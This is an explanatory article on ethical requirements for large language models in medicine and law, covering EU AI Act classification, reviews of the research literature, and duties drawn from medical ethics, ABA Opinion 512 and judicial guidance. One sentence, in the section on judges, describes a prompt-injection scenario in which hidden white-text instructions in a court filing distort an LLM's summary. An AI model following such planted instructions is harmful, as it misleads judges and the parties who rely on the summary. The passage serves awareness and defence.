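# Ethical requirements for large language models in high-risk domains

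## What is an ethical requirement, and what makes a domain high-risk?

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in response to a prompt. Doctors use LLMs to draft notes and letters, lawyers use them to search case law, and banks and public agencies use them to process applications. A mistake in this work can harm someone's health, lose them money, or deprive them of their liberty or rights. Researchers, professional bodies and regulators have therefore proposed ethical requirements, which are conditions that a system, or the organisation using it, must meet before and during use.

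An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge collection of documents. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly. The basic procedure does not check sentences against the facts, although developers can build such checks around the model.

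Setting conditions on an LLM is awkward because one model serves many purposes, and good answers to questions about blood tests are weak evidence that it will answer questions about leases well. An LLM can also produce fluent text that the input, the retrieved sources or the facts do not support, which is usually called hallucination, and the style of the text gives the reader no warning. Its behaviour can also change when the company behind the model updates it, or when a hospital rewrites the standing instructions that accompany every prompt, so a system that passed its tests in March may behave somewhat differently in June.

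### Two systems and the people around them

A hospital might use an assistant to draft discharge summaries. A discharge summary is the letter from which a patient's family doctor learns what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. The assistant collects the admission notes, test results and medication charts, and an LLM turns them into a draft, which a hospital doctor corrects and signs.

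When a lawyer types a question into a legal research assistant, software searches a database of statutes and judgments, and the LLM writes an answer from the passages found, with citations. The lawyer then decides what to rely on.

The provider is the organisation that develops such a system and puts it on the market. Often two companies share this role, one that trains the LLM and one that builds the hospital or legal product on top of it. The deployer is the hospital or law firm that puts the system to use. Professional users are the doctors and lawyers who work with the output and usually answer to a professional body for what they do with it. A lawyer who practises alone is both deployer and professional user. Affected persons are the patients and clients whom the output is about or for, and they may never learn that a machine drafted it.

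### Principle, requirement, criterion, safeguard

Agbese, Khan and Mohanani (2023), in *Implementing AI Ethics*, define ethical requirements as requirements for AI systems that derive from guidelines, principles or ethical codes, much as legal requirements derive from laws. They work from the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which start from four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) and arrive at seven requirements:

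- human agency and oversight, so that people stay in control of the system
- technical robustness and safety, including resistance to attack
- privacy and the proper handling of data
- transparency about what the system is and how it works
- fairness, which includes avoiding discrimination and making the system accessible
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability for the system and its results

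Most of these seven requirements are about as broad as the principles behind them. Agbese and colleagues match each requirement to its underlying principle in a table, and they list transparency as the principle behind "transparency". An engineer who reads "technical robustness and safety" still does not know what to build, and the engineer's managers may not know either. The researchers interviewed ten executives and consultants from Finnish software companies, who treated privacy as a legal obligation and had little specific notion of any other ethical requirement. Ten people found through personal contacts cannot represent an industry, but their answers do illustrate a real gap between naming a requirement and knowing what it means in practice.

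An ethical principle, such as "avoid harm", is a broad value that does not by itself settle what a system must do. An ethical requirement is specific enough that two people can look at the system's output and agree whether it complies. An invented example for the discharge assistant is "The draft must include every drug allergy in the patient's record." An acceptance criterion adds the measurement and threshold used to decide whether the assistant meets the requirement. For instance, the hospital might run the assistant on 2,000 past records that contain an allergy and have pharmacists compare each draft with its record. The assistant would pass if at most two drafts left out an allergy. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that helps to meet the requirement, such as having a pharmacist check the allergy section of every new draft before the doctor signs it.

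The requirement in this example is absolute, but the hospital's criterion allows one omission per thousand summaries, presumably because a pharmacist checks them. If she catches nine omissions in ten, about one summary in 10,000 goes out with an allergy missing. That rate holds only if she checks as carefully in the sixth month as in the first week. She may not, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. So the threshold depends partly on an ethical judgement about how much risk patients should bear, and partly on an uncertain prediction of how well the pharmacist will check.

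These levels are easy to confuse. A hospital that points to its pharmacist has described a safeguard, but hasn't shown how many allergies are still left out. Similarly, "a doctor reviews every draft" describes human oversight, meaning a named person's ability and authority to check, correct or stop a system, but doesn't show how often the doctor notices errors. Passing the test doesn't show that the principle has been met either, because a draft can list every allergy and still get a dose wrong.

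### High-stakes fields

Researchers mostly apply "high-risk" or "high-stakes" to whole fields in which a wrong or unfair output can seriously harm a person's health, safety, livelihood or rights. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) group finance, healthcare and law this way in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains*. They argue that all three rely on long professional training and highly confidential data, use documents that mix text with images or tables, face strict regulation with high legal risk, and need explainable and fair decisions.

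This is a reasonable way to choose what to study, but it is too coarse for deciding who has what obligations to whom. Mixed-format documents are a technical difficulty and have little to do with harm. Because the label covers a whole profession, it applies equally to software that proposes a criminal sentence and software that books the courtroom.

### High-risk uses in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses "high-risk" in a narrower, legal sense, for a class of AI systems whose providers and deployers have extra obligations, the first of which apply from December 2027. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models, including LLMs, according to their capabilities. The high-risk class can therefore cover a system that someone builds with an LLM and offers for a particular purpose, but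 not the LLM itself.

The fullest account of the boundary is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Individual examples may also change in the final version. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt that version by the end of 2026.

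A system can enter the class by two routes. One runs through product safety law. The system must be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product law must require an outside body to assess that product. The other route is a list in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
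4. employment
5. essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. the administration of justice and democratic processes

The Act names particular uses within each area, and the European Commission treats that list as exhaustive. Medicine is not one of the eight areas, but medical uses can count as high-risk under product law, or as essential services when a system helps decide who receives a public health benefit or which emergency patient is treated first. Finance is also covered under essential services, chiefly through credit scoring of individuals.

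Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a provider presents an LLM as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would deem its purpose to include them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests them. A deployer can also change the purpose. If a general chatbot was not classified as high-risk and a hospital started using it to rank emergency patients, the hospital would take on the obligations of a provider.

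A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects deviations from past decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. However, a listed system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, is always high-risk. Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they cannot qualify by splitting one system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess the combination.

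The cases below are based on the Commission's draft and two pages from its AI Act Service Desk, *Administration of justice and democratic processes* and *Essential Services*. An LLM could handle each case.

| What the system does | High-risk? | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests to a judge which precedents apply to the facts of a case | Yes | Helps a court to interpret and apply the law |
| Suggests the same precedents to a party's lawyer | No | The lawyer does not act on the court's behalf |
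| Changes the format of court documents | No | Narrow procedural task |
| Proofreads a judgment without changing its content | No | Improves finished human work |
| Ranks patients in an emergency department | Yes | Sets priorities in emergency care |
| Summarises medical reports for an official who decides on health benefits | No | Narrow task, and the official must review the reports |
| Answers that official's legal questions about one applicant's claim | Yes | Materially influences the decision |

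If a provider sold the same research product to a judge and to the barrister appearing before her, only the judge's version would be high-risk. The classification depends on whether the user is the court or acts on its behalf. In the European Commission's reading, an expert whom the court appoints may count as acting on its behalf, but an expert whom a party hires does not. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to protect judicial decisions, but it does not correspond very well to harm to individuals. A client can lose a case because her lawyer relied on a precedent invented by software that falls outside Annex III. A law firm's legal research assistant is used in a high-stakes field but is not covered by this entry in the Act, so most of the case for imposing requirements on it has to come from elsewhere.

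In the courts, it is difficult to separate retrieval from interpretation. A tool that finds judgments by keyword is a search engine, but one that resolves an ambiguity or draws a legal conclusion from what it finds is probably high-risk. LLMs are hard to classify because they tend to do both in one answer. The European Commission gives "identifying the relevant legal aspects and summarising the text" as an example of interpretation, yet the AI Act Service Desk exempts a public case-law database that takes questions in ordinary language and summarises the decisions it returns. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that the database answers general queries while the high-risk tool starts from the facts of a pending case, although a judge can type those facts into either one.

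Human review raises a similar problem. The European Commission says that a provider cannot lower a system's class just by adding a human reviewer. In the benefits example, though, the official's duty to review the reports is part of the reason for the exemption. The Commission answers that human involvement can help to show that the system's own task is narrow. This is consistent in principle, but whether the task stays narrow in practice depends on whether officials with long queues open the reports.

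The discharge assistant is harder to classify than any case in the table. It neither decides who qualifies for care nor ranks patients, so Annex III does not obviously cover it, and its status depends on whether it is a medical device and, if so, in which class. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group explains in its guidance *MDCG 2025-6* (MDCG, 2025) that an ordinary class I device, the lowest class, needs no outside assessment and is not high-risk, while a device in class IIa or above is high-risk. But experts disagree or are unsure about whether such tools are medical devices, and they placed summarisation tools for clinicians in a regulatory grey area, according to Citeline's trade-press report *AI Clinical Summarization Tools Sit In 'Regulatory Grey Area', Experts Warn*.

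Whether a system is high-risk probably depends largely on small features. *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*, an unofficial summary of EU guidance, counts software that recommends treatment for a specific patient as a medical device, but not an administrative module of a patient-record system. A discharge assistant that only copies the medication list into a letter is close to the administrative module. If the provider adds a function that proposes a lower dose for a patient with failing kidneys, the assistant becomes a medical device and very likely a high-risk system, even if the underlying LLM has not changed.

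## Which requirements does the research literature name most often?

Safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability appear in almost every review of the research. Reviewers disagree about which comes up most, and much of the disagreement comes from how they sorted the papers.

To rank requirements by how often they appear, reviewers search publication databases using fixed terms, exclude papers that don't meet their written criteria, and record the ethical issues discussed in the rest. Most of these papers describe concerns without stating the corresponding requirements, but these are usually easy to infer. For example, the concern that a model may leak patient records implies a requirement to keep those records confidential.

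### Four reviews and their counts

In *Ethical Concerns of Generative AI and Mitigation Strategies*, Huang, Arora and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 papers selected from 5,013 records. They searched six databases, none specialising in medicine or law, in April and May 2024. They extracted 130 issues from the papers and grouped them into 17 themes under five headings. Privacy appears in 26 papers, bias in 25, safety in 20, transparency in 17 and accountability in 10, and a paper can count under more than one heading. In the conclusion of a revised version, however, Huang and colleagues call bias the most discussed concern.

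In *Ethical Issues in Large Language Models*, Laakso, Kemell and Nurminen (2024) reviewed 116 papers from many fields. They searched for papers in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. They recorded 434 issues, sorted them into 39 categories, and assigned each category to one of the seven requirements in the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Biased training data or output was the most common category by a wide margin, with 65 papers. The table below shows the total for each requirement, calculated by adding up the papers they list in each category.

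The other two reviews deal only with medicine. Fareed, Fatima and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of ethical considerations of large language models in healthcare*, searched up to June 2025 and included 27 papers, all open access. They gave each paper one main heading, and the most common was bias, with seven papers.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, also searched up to June 2025, using two international and two Chinese databases. They study medical AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task with some independence and may use other software. Only 12 of their 58 sources deal with agents in this strict sense. Another 24 cover related tools such as chatbots, and 22 are legal, policy or ethical texts. Safety comes up most often by a clear margin, in 41 sources.

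| Requirement | Huang and colleagues (39 papers) | Laakso and colleagues (434 issues) | Fareed and colleagues (27 papers) | Li and colleagues (58 sources) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 26 | 28 | 3 | 18 |
| Fairness | 25 | 148 | 7 | 19 |
| Safety and reliability | 20 | 55 | 4 | 41 |
| Transparency | 17 | 73 | 4 | 15 |
| Accountability | 10 | 17 | 4 | 22 |
| Autonomy | No separate count | 58, including oversight | 1 | 16 |

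A few headings do not fit these rows. Laakso and colleagues list 55 further issues under societal and environmental well-being. Fareed and colleagues count two papers on misinformation and one on equity. Li and colleagues count nine sources on access and four on human oversight.

### What the requirements mean in practice

The table below lists the five common requirements and four that tend not to show up in the counts. The examples are invented, and each row is only a broad heading.

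| Requirement | Plain meaning | Medical example | Legal example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | The output is accurate enough for its use, and errors do not cause serious harm | A discharge summary gives the right dose of each medicine | Every judgment cited in an answer exists and supports the point |
| Fairness | The system does not serve some groups worse than others without good reason | Two patients who differ only in ethnicity get the same advice on pain relief | A draft bail report stays the same when only the defendant's race changes |
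| Privacy | Personal and confidential information reaches only people entitled to it | A chatbot never reveals one patient's record to another | A client's documents do not become training data for the provider's next model |
| Transparency | People know that they are dealing with machine output and can find out what it rests on | A letter tells the patient that an LLM drafted it | A research assistant links each statement of law to its source |
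| Accountability | An identifiable person or organisation answers for the result and corrects errors | The hospital has decided who investigates a wrong dose | The lawyer who signs a court filing answers for its citations |
| Autonomy | Affected persons can make informed choices about their own case | A patient can refuse to have an LLM summarise the consultation | A client hears the real options before deciding whether to settle |
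| Access | The benefits do not depend on income, language or disability | A symptom checker works as well in Urdu as in English | A legal aid client gets a tool as reliable as a corporate client's |
| Contestability | An affected person can challenge an output and have a human reconsider it | A patient can ask a nurse to review an automated triage ranking | A benefits claimant can appeal against a decision that relied on a generated summary |
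| Environmental cost | The energy and materials used are in proportion to the benefit | A hospital picks a smaller model where it performs equally well | A law firm asks its provider for energy figures before buying |

### Why the rankings differ

Fareed and colleagues had to choose one heading for papers that raise several problems, and some of those papers could easily have gone under another. They filed two studies under accountability, one in which GPT-4 left critical details out of emergency advice and one on omissions in case reports drafted by ChatGPT. They filed a third under transparency, in which chatbots rated responses to suicidal people as more appropriate than experts did. A paper on hallucinations in an eye-care assistant is missing from their totals. All four could reasonably count as safety papers. One of the seven bias papers presents a mental health model whose main reported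 merits are accuracy and interpretability. Counting the four papers under safety and removing this one from bias would put safety ahead, eight papers to six.

Privacy's rank depends heavily on the choice of headings, even when papers can count more than once. Privacy comes first of five headings for Huang and colleagues and sixth of seven for Laakso and colleagues. One reason is that Huang and colleagues file papers on models that memorise and repeat their training data under privacy, while Laakso and colleagues put 17 such papers under technical robustness, although they describe the problem as equally one of privacy. Moving those 17 papers to privacy would raise its total in the review by Laakso and colleagues from 28 to 45.

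The totals also depend on how many categories each requirement is divided into. Laakso and colleagues divided fairness into six categories and privacy into three, so a paper that discusses biased output, discrimination and toxic language adds three to the fairness total. Fairness would probably lead anyway, given the 65 papers on bias alone, but its two-to-one lead over transparency means little. Of the 73 transparency issues, 27 concern academic integrity and the tracing of sources, 14 concern copyright, and only 10 concern a lack of transparency as such.

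The figures from Huang and colleagues and from Li and colleagues are easier to compare, because both teams can count a source under several headings and average about two and a half headings per source. Safety appears in 51% of the papers Huang and colleagues reviewed and 71% of the sources Li and colleagues reviewed. Accountability is also less common in Huang's review than in Li's (26% compared with 38%), while privacy (67% compared with 31%) and fairness (64% compared with 33%) are more common.

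Safety, privacy, bias and transparency each appear in seven of the ten healthcare papers in the revised version by Huang and colleagues, which doesn't strongly support the idea that medicine puts more emphasis on safety than other fields do. The move from chatbots to agents may help explain the rise of accountability. Li and colleagues point out that an agent can carry an early error through the later steps of a task, and that responsibility for the outcome then spreads across the developer, the hospital and the clinician. Another possible explanation is that more than a third of their sources are legal, policy or ethical texts, and people who write those tend to ask who is responsible.

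The search dates explain some of the remaining differences between the counts. Cheating and loss of learning was one of the most common concerns in the papers that Laakso and colleagues found in mid-2023, appearing in 21 of them, because chatbots had just reached the classroom. Huang and colleagues stopped searching in 2024, and 18 of their 39 papers deal with ChatGPT. Both sets of counts reflect researchers' concerns about early chatbots, so they are a poor guide to systems that can look up a record, draft an order and send it.

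The two later reviews differ from the earlier ones mainly on accountability, which was last in both earlier reviews but is second for Li and colleagues and tied for second for Fareed and colleagues. No later review gives a reason to drop any of the five requirements. Li and colleagues published in November 2026, but their newest sources date from June 2025.

Only three of the 39 papers in the Huang review belong to the legal field, so law has little effect on these numbers. Two of the three discuss the ethics of LLMs in general. The third reports a test for racial bias in a legal language model built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The researchers masked references to race in the text and compared the probabilities that the model gave to "White" and "Black". All three papers discuss bias and one discusses privacy, but three papers are too few to show that lawyers worry less about confidentiality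 than doctors do.

### What a count of mentions can show

A high count shows that many researchers have raised a concern, which is a decent reason to put it on a checklist, but it does not show that the concern matters more than others. Li and colleagues make this point about their own figures, which measure how widely the sources report a risk, not how often harm occurs or how bad it is. Some requirements are also much easier to study. A researcher can look for bias by changing the patient's sex in a prompt and comparing the two answers, whereas finding out who pays for an error may take years of complaints and lawsuits. There would probably be more papers on bias even if liability mattered just as much.

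Counts are also less useful for ranking requirements when nearly every paper mentions the same ones. Yarar, Addis and colleagues (2026) covered 42 reviews in their umbrella review (a review of reviews), *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*. They report that technical capability was the most frequent concern, followed by ethical, legal and societal concerns and then by costs. But they divided the technical group into four themes and the ethical group into two. Among the individual themes, legal, ethical and safety concerns were the most widespread, appearing in 41 of the 42 reviews. Data quality and reliability came next with 39, but a difference of two reviews is too small to justify prioritizing one theme over the other.

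The five headings of Huang and colleagues closely match the best-known AI ethics frameworks, partly because the team chose them with four such frameworks in view. The match is therefore not fully independent confirmation. In the revised version, they add that the five were also the most recurrent categories in their coding of the papers. This gives the headings some support, but people who already have five categories in mind tend to find material that fits them.

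The same objection applies to Laakso and colleagues' conclusion that LLMs raise no fundamentally new kind of ethical issue. They reached it because every issue fitted one of the EU's seven requirements, but they had to put student cheating under human agency and copyright under transparency. Almost any issue would have fitted categories that broad. They also left accountability, safety and the environment out of their search terms because these words brought in too many irrelevant papers. They acknowledge that this may have excluded relevant work, and it probably helps explain why accountability came last.

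Reviewers of ethics select papers that discuss ethics, so their counts are weak evidence of how often the people who build and test systems consider it. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, a 2026 review of 20 studies of mental health chatbots, found that only three mentioned potential harms, and only briefly. None of the 20 systematically audited its chatbot's safety for high-risk users, although safety features prominently in the ethics reviews.

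Yarar and colleagues also graded the quality of the 42 reviews they included, using a standard checklist. They rated 40 critically low, including the one by Fareed and colleagues, and the other two low. Only six had a protocol written in advance, and only one justified its exclusions. The checklist comes from research on medical treatments, so its grades may be a little harsh for reviews that map opinions. Still, without a protocol, readers can't tell whether reviewers settled their categories before or after seeing the papers. Yarar and colleagues also could not establish how far the reviews drew on the same studies. If they overlap heavily, a concern that appears in 40 reviews may come from far fewer papers.

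Thirteen of the 39 papers in the Huang review included some empirical evaluation, either to investigate a proposed remedy or to test it. The other 26 argued for remedies on conceptual grounds. In the revised version, Huang and colleagues counted only full evaluations with clear outcome measures, and five papers qualified. One tested remedy limits how much sensitive patient data a healthcare chatbot receives. It reduced exposure without making the chatbot worse, but only in controlled experiments. These papers show hospitals that privacy is a common concern, but they provide much less evidence about which privacy measures work on a ward.

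### Requirements that the counts underrate

Patient autonomy has a low count largely because reviewers counted it under other headings. Huang and colleagues put autonomy under accountability and consent under privacy, so neither appears separately in their ranking. Li and colleagues gave autonomy, consent and trust their own heading and counted 16 sources under it, one more than for transparency. The Finnish review lists 58 issues under human agency and oversight, but most are not about patient autonomy: 21 concern cheating and lost learning, and another 16 concern fake news and misinformation.

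Consent seems to be neglected, however it is categorized. Yarar and colleagues found that only nine of the 42 reviews they examined discussed getting consent to collect personal data, and only one of those tried to explain what consent involves. Three reviews proposed using LLMs to streamline consent forms.

Access is similarly obscured, because reviewers often treat it as part of fairness. But a system may treat all its users alike and still be useless to people who can't afford it or don't speak English. How important access looks in a review seems to depend mostly on whether it gets its own heading. Fareed and colleagues assigned one paper to equity, a study of chatbots for maternal care, while Laakso and colleagues list 27 papers on how LLMs promote inequality, including through subscription fees and weaker performance in other languages. Velmovitsky, Arbuckle and Papadopoulou (2026)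 made equity and access one of their five themes in *Ethical considerations of large language models*, an editorial that introduces ten papers on health.

None of the four reviews has a heading for contestability, but two recommend it. Huang and colleagues want clear channels for challenging and appealing decisions made with an LLM's help, and Li and colleagues want accessible procedures for complaint, independent review and remedy. Contestability probably lacks a heading because these reviews collect concerns, and people need contestability after a concern has come true. Human oversight may be underrepresented for the same reason. It has only four sources as a separate theme in the Li review, although it recurs throughout the governance measures proposed there.

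Environmental cost appears in 11 of the 116 papers in the Finnish review and has no heading in the other three. One of the four frameworks that Huang and colleagues consulted, from the engineering association IEEE, stresses environmental sustainability, but none of their five headings covers it. It fits awkwardly with medicine and law, where professionals owe duties mainly to a particular patient or client, because electricity use harms people outside the case. It can also conflict with the requirements that do get counted. Laakso and colleagues cite work in which making a model fairer tended to make it less sustainable, and a hospital that ranks its requirements by number of mentions would miss that trade-off.

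## How are requirements derived from the ethics of medicine and law?

Many proposals for LLMs start from the duties that doctors and lawyers already owe to patients, clients and courts. They identify how an LLM could lead someone to breach a duty, then specify what the system and its user must each do to prevent that. For example, a doctor must keep a patient's record confidential. A hospital may breach that duty by sending the record to an outside company's model, so it needs a contract that forbids the company from keeping or reusing the record.

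Deriving requirements from professional ethics avoids some of the problems with counting papers. Professionals have argued over their duties for decades, and licensing bodies already enforce many of them. The method also identifies requirements missing from the ethics reviews, such as limits on what a lawyer may charge for work that an LLM did in seconds. But the codes were written for human professionals, which causes problems when software does part of the work.

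### The four principles and a discharge summary

Medical ethics teaching relies heavily on four principles, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Beneficence means acting for the patient's good, and non-maleficence means avoiding harm. Autonomy means respecting the patient's own decisions. Justice means treating patients fairly, including when care is scarce. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) notes that the four principles remain central to teaching and practice despite long-standing criticism, and that autonomy often takes precedence when they conflict.

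The table applies the principles to the discharge assistant. The requirements are invented, and a hospital could derive many others.

| Principle | What the assistant must do | What the doctor or hospital must do |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Include what the family doctor needs to continue treatment, such as tests still awaiting a result | Ask family doctors whether the letters are useful |
| Non-maleficence | List only medicines and doses that match the medication chart | Compare the list with the chart before signing |
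| Autonomy | Record any treatment that the patient refused, and never present it as planned | Ask whether the patient objects to sharing particular details |
| Justice | Produce equally complete drafts for patients who needed an interpreter | Compare error rates between groups of patients |

The principles leave some hard choices open. If a patient asks the hospital to leave a psychiatric diagnosis out of the letter, respecting her autonomy would mean omitting it, but her family doctor may then prescribe something that interacts dangerously with her new medicine. A hospital doctor would discuss this with her, but the drafting assistant never meets her. It is therefore reasonable to require the assistant to flag her request and leave the decision to the doctor who signs the letter.

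Most of the requirements that researchers name most often come from these principles. Safety follows from non-maleficence, fairness from justice, and privacy and transparency mostly from autonomy. Accountability doesn't follow from any of them, because they describe how to treat a patient on the assumption that an identifiable person is giving the treatment.

### Six interventions for medical agents

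That assumption is weakest for agents that make clinical decisions with little or no human supervision. Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, propose six measures to make such agents respect the four principles:

1. An "ethical reasoning module" reviews the agent's decisions, discusses them with the agent and keeps a record that people can audit. Regulators would have to approve the module.
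2. A human steps in when a decision crosses a preset threshold, for instance because its outcome is irreversible. The system records who that human is.
3. A preference profile gives the agent the patient's wishes and beliefs, and the patient can update it as circumstances change.
4. Hospital ethics committees receive training and review templates for agents' decisions.
5. An international consortium maintains an open collection of ethical scenarios for testing agents before and after deployment.
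6. Regulators authorise time-limited trials in real clinics, known as regulatory sandboxes, and monitor them closely.

Bisson and colleagues motivate the proposal with a fictional 67-year-old patient with metastatic pancreatic cancer. Two lines of treatment have failed, and the patient wants aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis. If the agent recommends palliative care, it sets aside the patient's autonomy. If it gives a third line of treatment and the patient dies of the toxic effects, it violates beneficence and non-maleficence.

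The case supports some interventions better than others. A preference profile would make no difference, because the agent in the story already has the patient's stated wishes and gives them less weight. Human override would help a great deal, since a toxic treatment with little chance of benefit should cross any reasonable threshold. The reasoning module could help if it caught the conflict, but a module built on the same LLM as the agent might well miss the same things.

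Bisson and colleagues report no test of the six measures. Most of the measures are safeguards or ways of evaluating an agent, so a hospital could adopt all six and still not have decided what the agent should do for a particular patient. The measures could also create a lot of paperwork. Bisson and colleagues want special review tools because they expect that agents may document more ethical trade-offs than a committee can read.

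### A lawyer's duties under Formal Opinion 512

In July 2024 the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512, which applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. The committee based the opinion on the ABA's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states use as a template for their own binding rules. The opinion is persuasive but not binding, as the law firm Katten points out in *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*, and state bars and courts may take a different view.

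The duty of competence requires a lawyer to have a reasonable understanding of what the tool she uses can and cannot do, but she need not become a technical expert. How much of its output she must check depends on the tool and the task. The committee gives the example of a lawyer who tests a contract-summarising tool by checking a sample by hand, and who may then have grounds to check less of the rest. A lawyer using a legal research assistant could test it on questions she has already researched and find out how recent its case law is. The committee does not specify how well a tool must perform in such a test.

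Before entering a client's information into a tool, a lawyer must consider who might see it, including colleagues inside the firm who should not have it. If the tool learns from what its users enter, she first needs the client's informed consent, and the committee does not accept a standard clause in the engagement letter as consent. Katten reports that Florida's bar recommends getting consent whenever using a third-party program would involve disclosing confidential information. A research query can easily reveal a client's affairs even if it doesn't name the client, so the provider's policy on storing queries matters as much as the lawyer's discretion.

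The duty of communication requires a lawyer to tell a client about her use of an LLM if the client asks, and to raise it herself when the output will influence a significant decision in the case. She probably need not mention using an LLM to find a precedent that she then reads and assesses herself. But she must tell the client if she relies on the LLM's estimate of the chance of winning when she advises a settlement.

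The duty of candour to the court forbids lawyers from making false statements of law or fact to a judge. The committee therefore expects lawyers to check both the citations and the analysis before filing, and courts have already sanctioned some who did not. Invented cases are the best-known problem, but the committee also lists missing controlling authority among the errors to look for. Such omissions may be harder to catch. A lawyer can look up each cited case to confirm that it exists, but nothing in the assistant's answer will alert her to a missing binding precedent that hurts her client's case. A firm could derive from this duty a requirement that the tool's searches find adverse authority as reliably as favourable authority.

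Partners and managers also have a duty of supervision, which requires them to set a clear policy on permitted uses, train their staff, and look into a vendor's security and reliability before buying. The rule on supervising nonlawyers covers software fairly easily because the ABA changed the rule's title in 2012 from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance".

Fees must be reasonable, and a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for hours she worked. In the committee's example, a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool to draft a pleading may bill for that time and for the time she spends reviewing the draft. She generally may not bill a client for learning to use a tool that she will use for all her clients. A flat fee may become unreasonable if the tool does most of the work that the fee used to cover.

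Almost all of these conditions apply to the lawyer or her firm, so a provider has to work out what a lawyer would need from the product to comply with them. She would need links to sources, a record of how recent the database is, and a contract that keeps queries out of training data.

### What courts require of judges

A judge owes the parties an independent decision based on the evidence. UNESCO surveyed more than 500 people working in courts in 96 countries about their use of generative AI, and most saw a need for guidelines, according to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*. UNESCO published its guidelines for courts and tribunals in December 2025. Their fifteen principles cover matters such as human oversight, transparency, accountability and human rights, according to Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025). The guidelines address court institutions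 as well as individual judges, according to CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*.

National bodies agree closely that AI may support judges but may not judge in their place. The Philippine Supreme Court adopted this rule in February 2026, according to Daily Tribune's *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary* (2026). Quebec's courts followed in September, reserving reasoning, deliberation and the assessment of evidence for judges, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). Whitehead's *Morocco's Judiciary Issues AI Rules* (2026) reported on 4 December that Morocco's judicial council had issued similar guidelines. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* repeated the rule for England and Wales in October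 2026.

It is less clear where support ends. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) gives the most concrete answer, for England and Wales. Judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name, and they must always read the underlying documents. They must also check any information from an AI tool before relying on it, and treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published.

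The judiciary lists summarising long texts as a potentially useful task for LLMs. A judge who must read the documents anyway saves less time with a summary, but reading them gives her a chance to notice if the summary doesn't match. For example, a party could hide instructions in a filing as white text on a white background. The judge would not see them, but an LLM processing the file might follow them and distort its summary.

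The same guidance advises judges against using AI for legal analysis, or for legal research they can't verify independently. One reason it gives is that public chatbots do not produce convincing legal reasoning. That reason is based on the chatbots of 2025 and becomes weaker as models improve. Judges' duty to decide cases personally doesn't depend on how good the models are, so it should last longer.

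Canada has already moved towards wider judicial use of AI. *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), the Canadian Judicial Council's first edition, opens with a preamble against delegating judicial decisions. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the second edition, from October 2026, encourages judges to use AI within limits and gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Judges will not usually have to disclose that they used AI, just as they need not disclose help from a law clerk. The court, however, must be ready to explain which tools it uses and how it evaluated, approved and secured them.

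This division makes sense because a judge can check a paragraph but can hardly audit the product that generated it. It also means that a litigant knows which products the court has approved, but not whether the judge used one in her case.

In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, Satterthwaite (2025), the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, asks states to consider first which problems of justice AI could help to solve and whether it is fit for that purpose. A court that skips this step may write requirements for a tool it does not need.

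### Turning a code into test questions

Detailed rules make it possible to test a model directly. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, based such a test on six sets of Chinese rules on human reproduction, including rules on fertility treatment and sperm banks. Students extracted 194 articles, and two specialists in medical ethics cut these to 168. An LLM called QwQ then wrote questions from the viewpoints of patients, donors, clinic staff and ethics committee members, each with a realistic case that conceals a breach of one article. The specialists discarded 136 faulty questions and kept 986, of which 906 were open-ended and 80 multiple-choice.

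Xu and colleagues put the questions to eight models between July and September 2025. They trained a version of QwQ to score the open-ended answers for two kinds of problem. The first was a factual error or a statement that contradicts the Chinese rules. The second was advice that encourages illegal or unsafe behaviour or leaves out a necessary warning.

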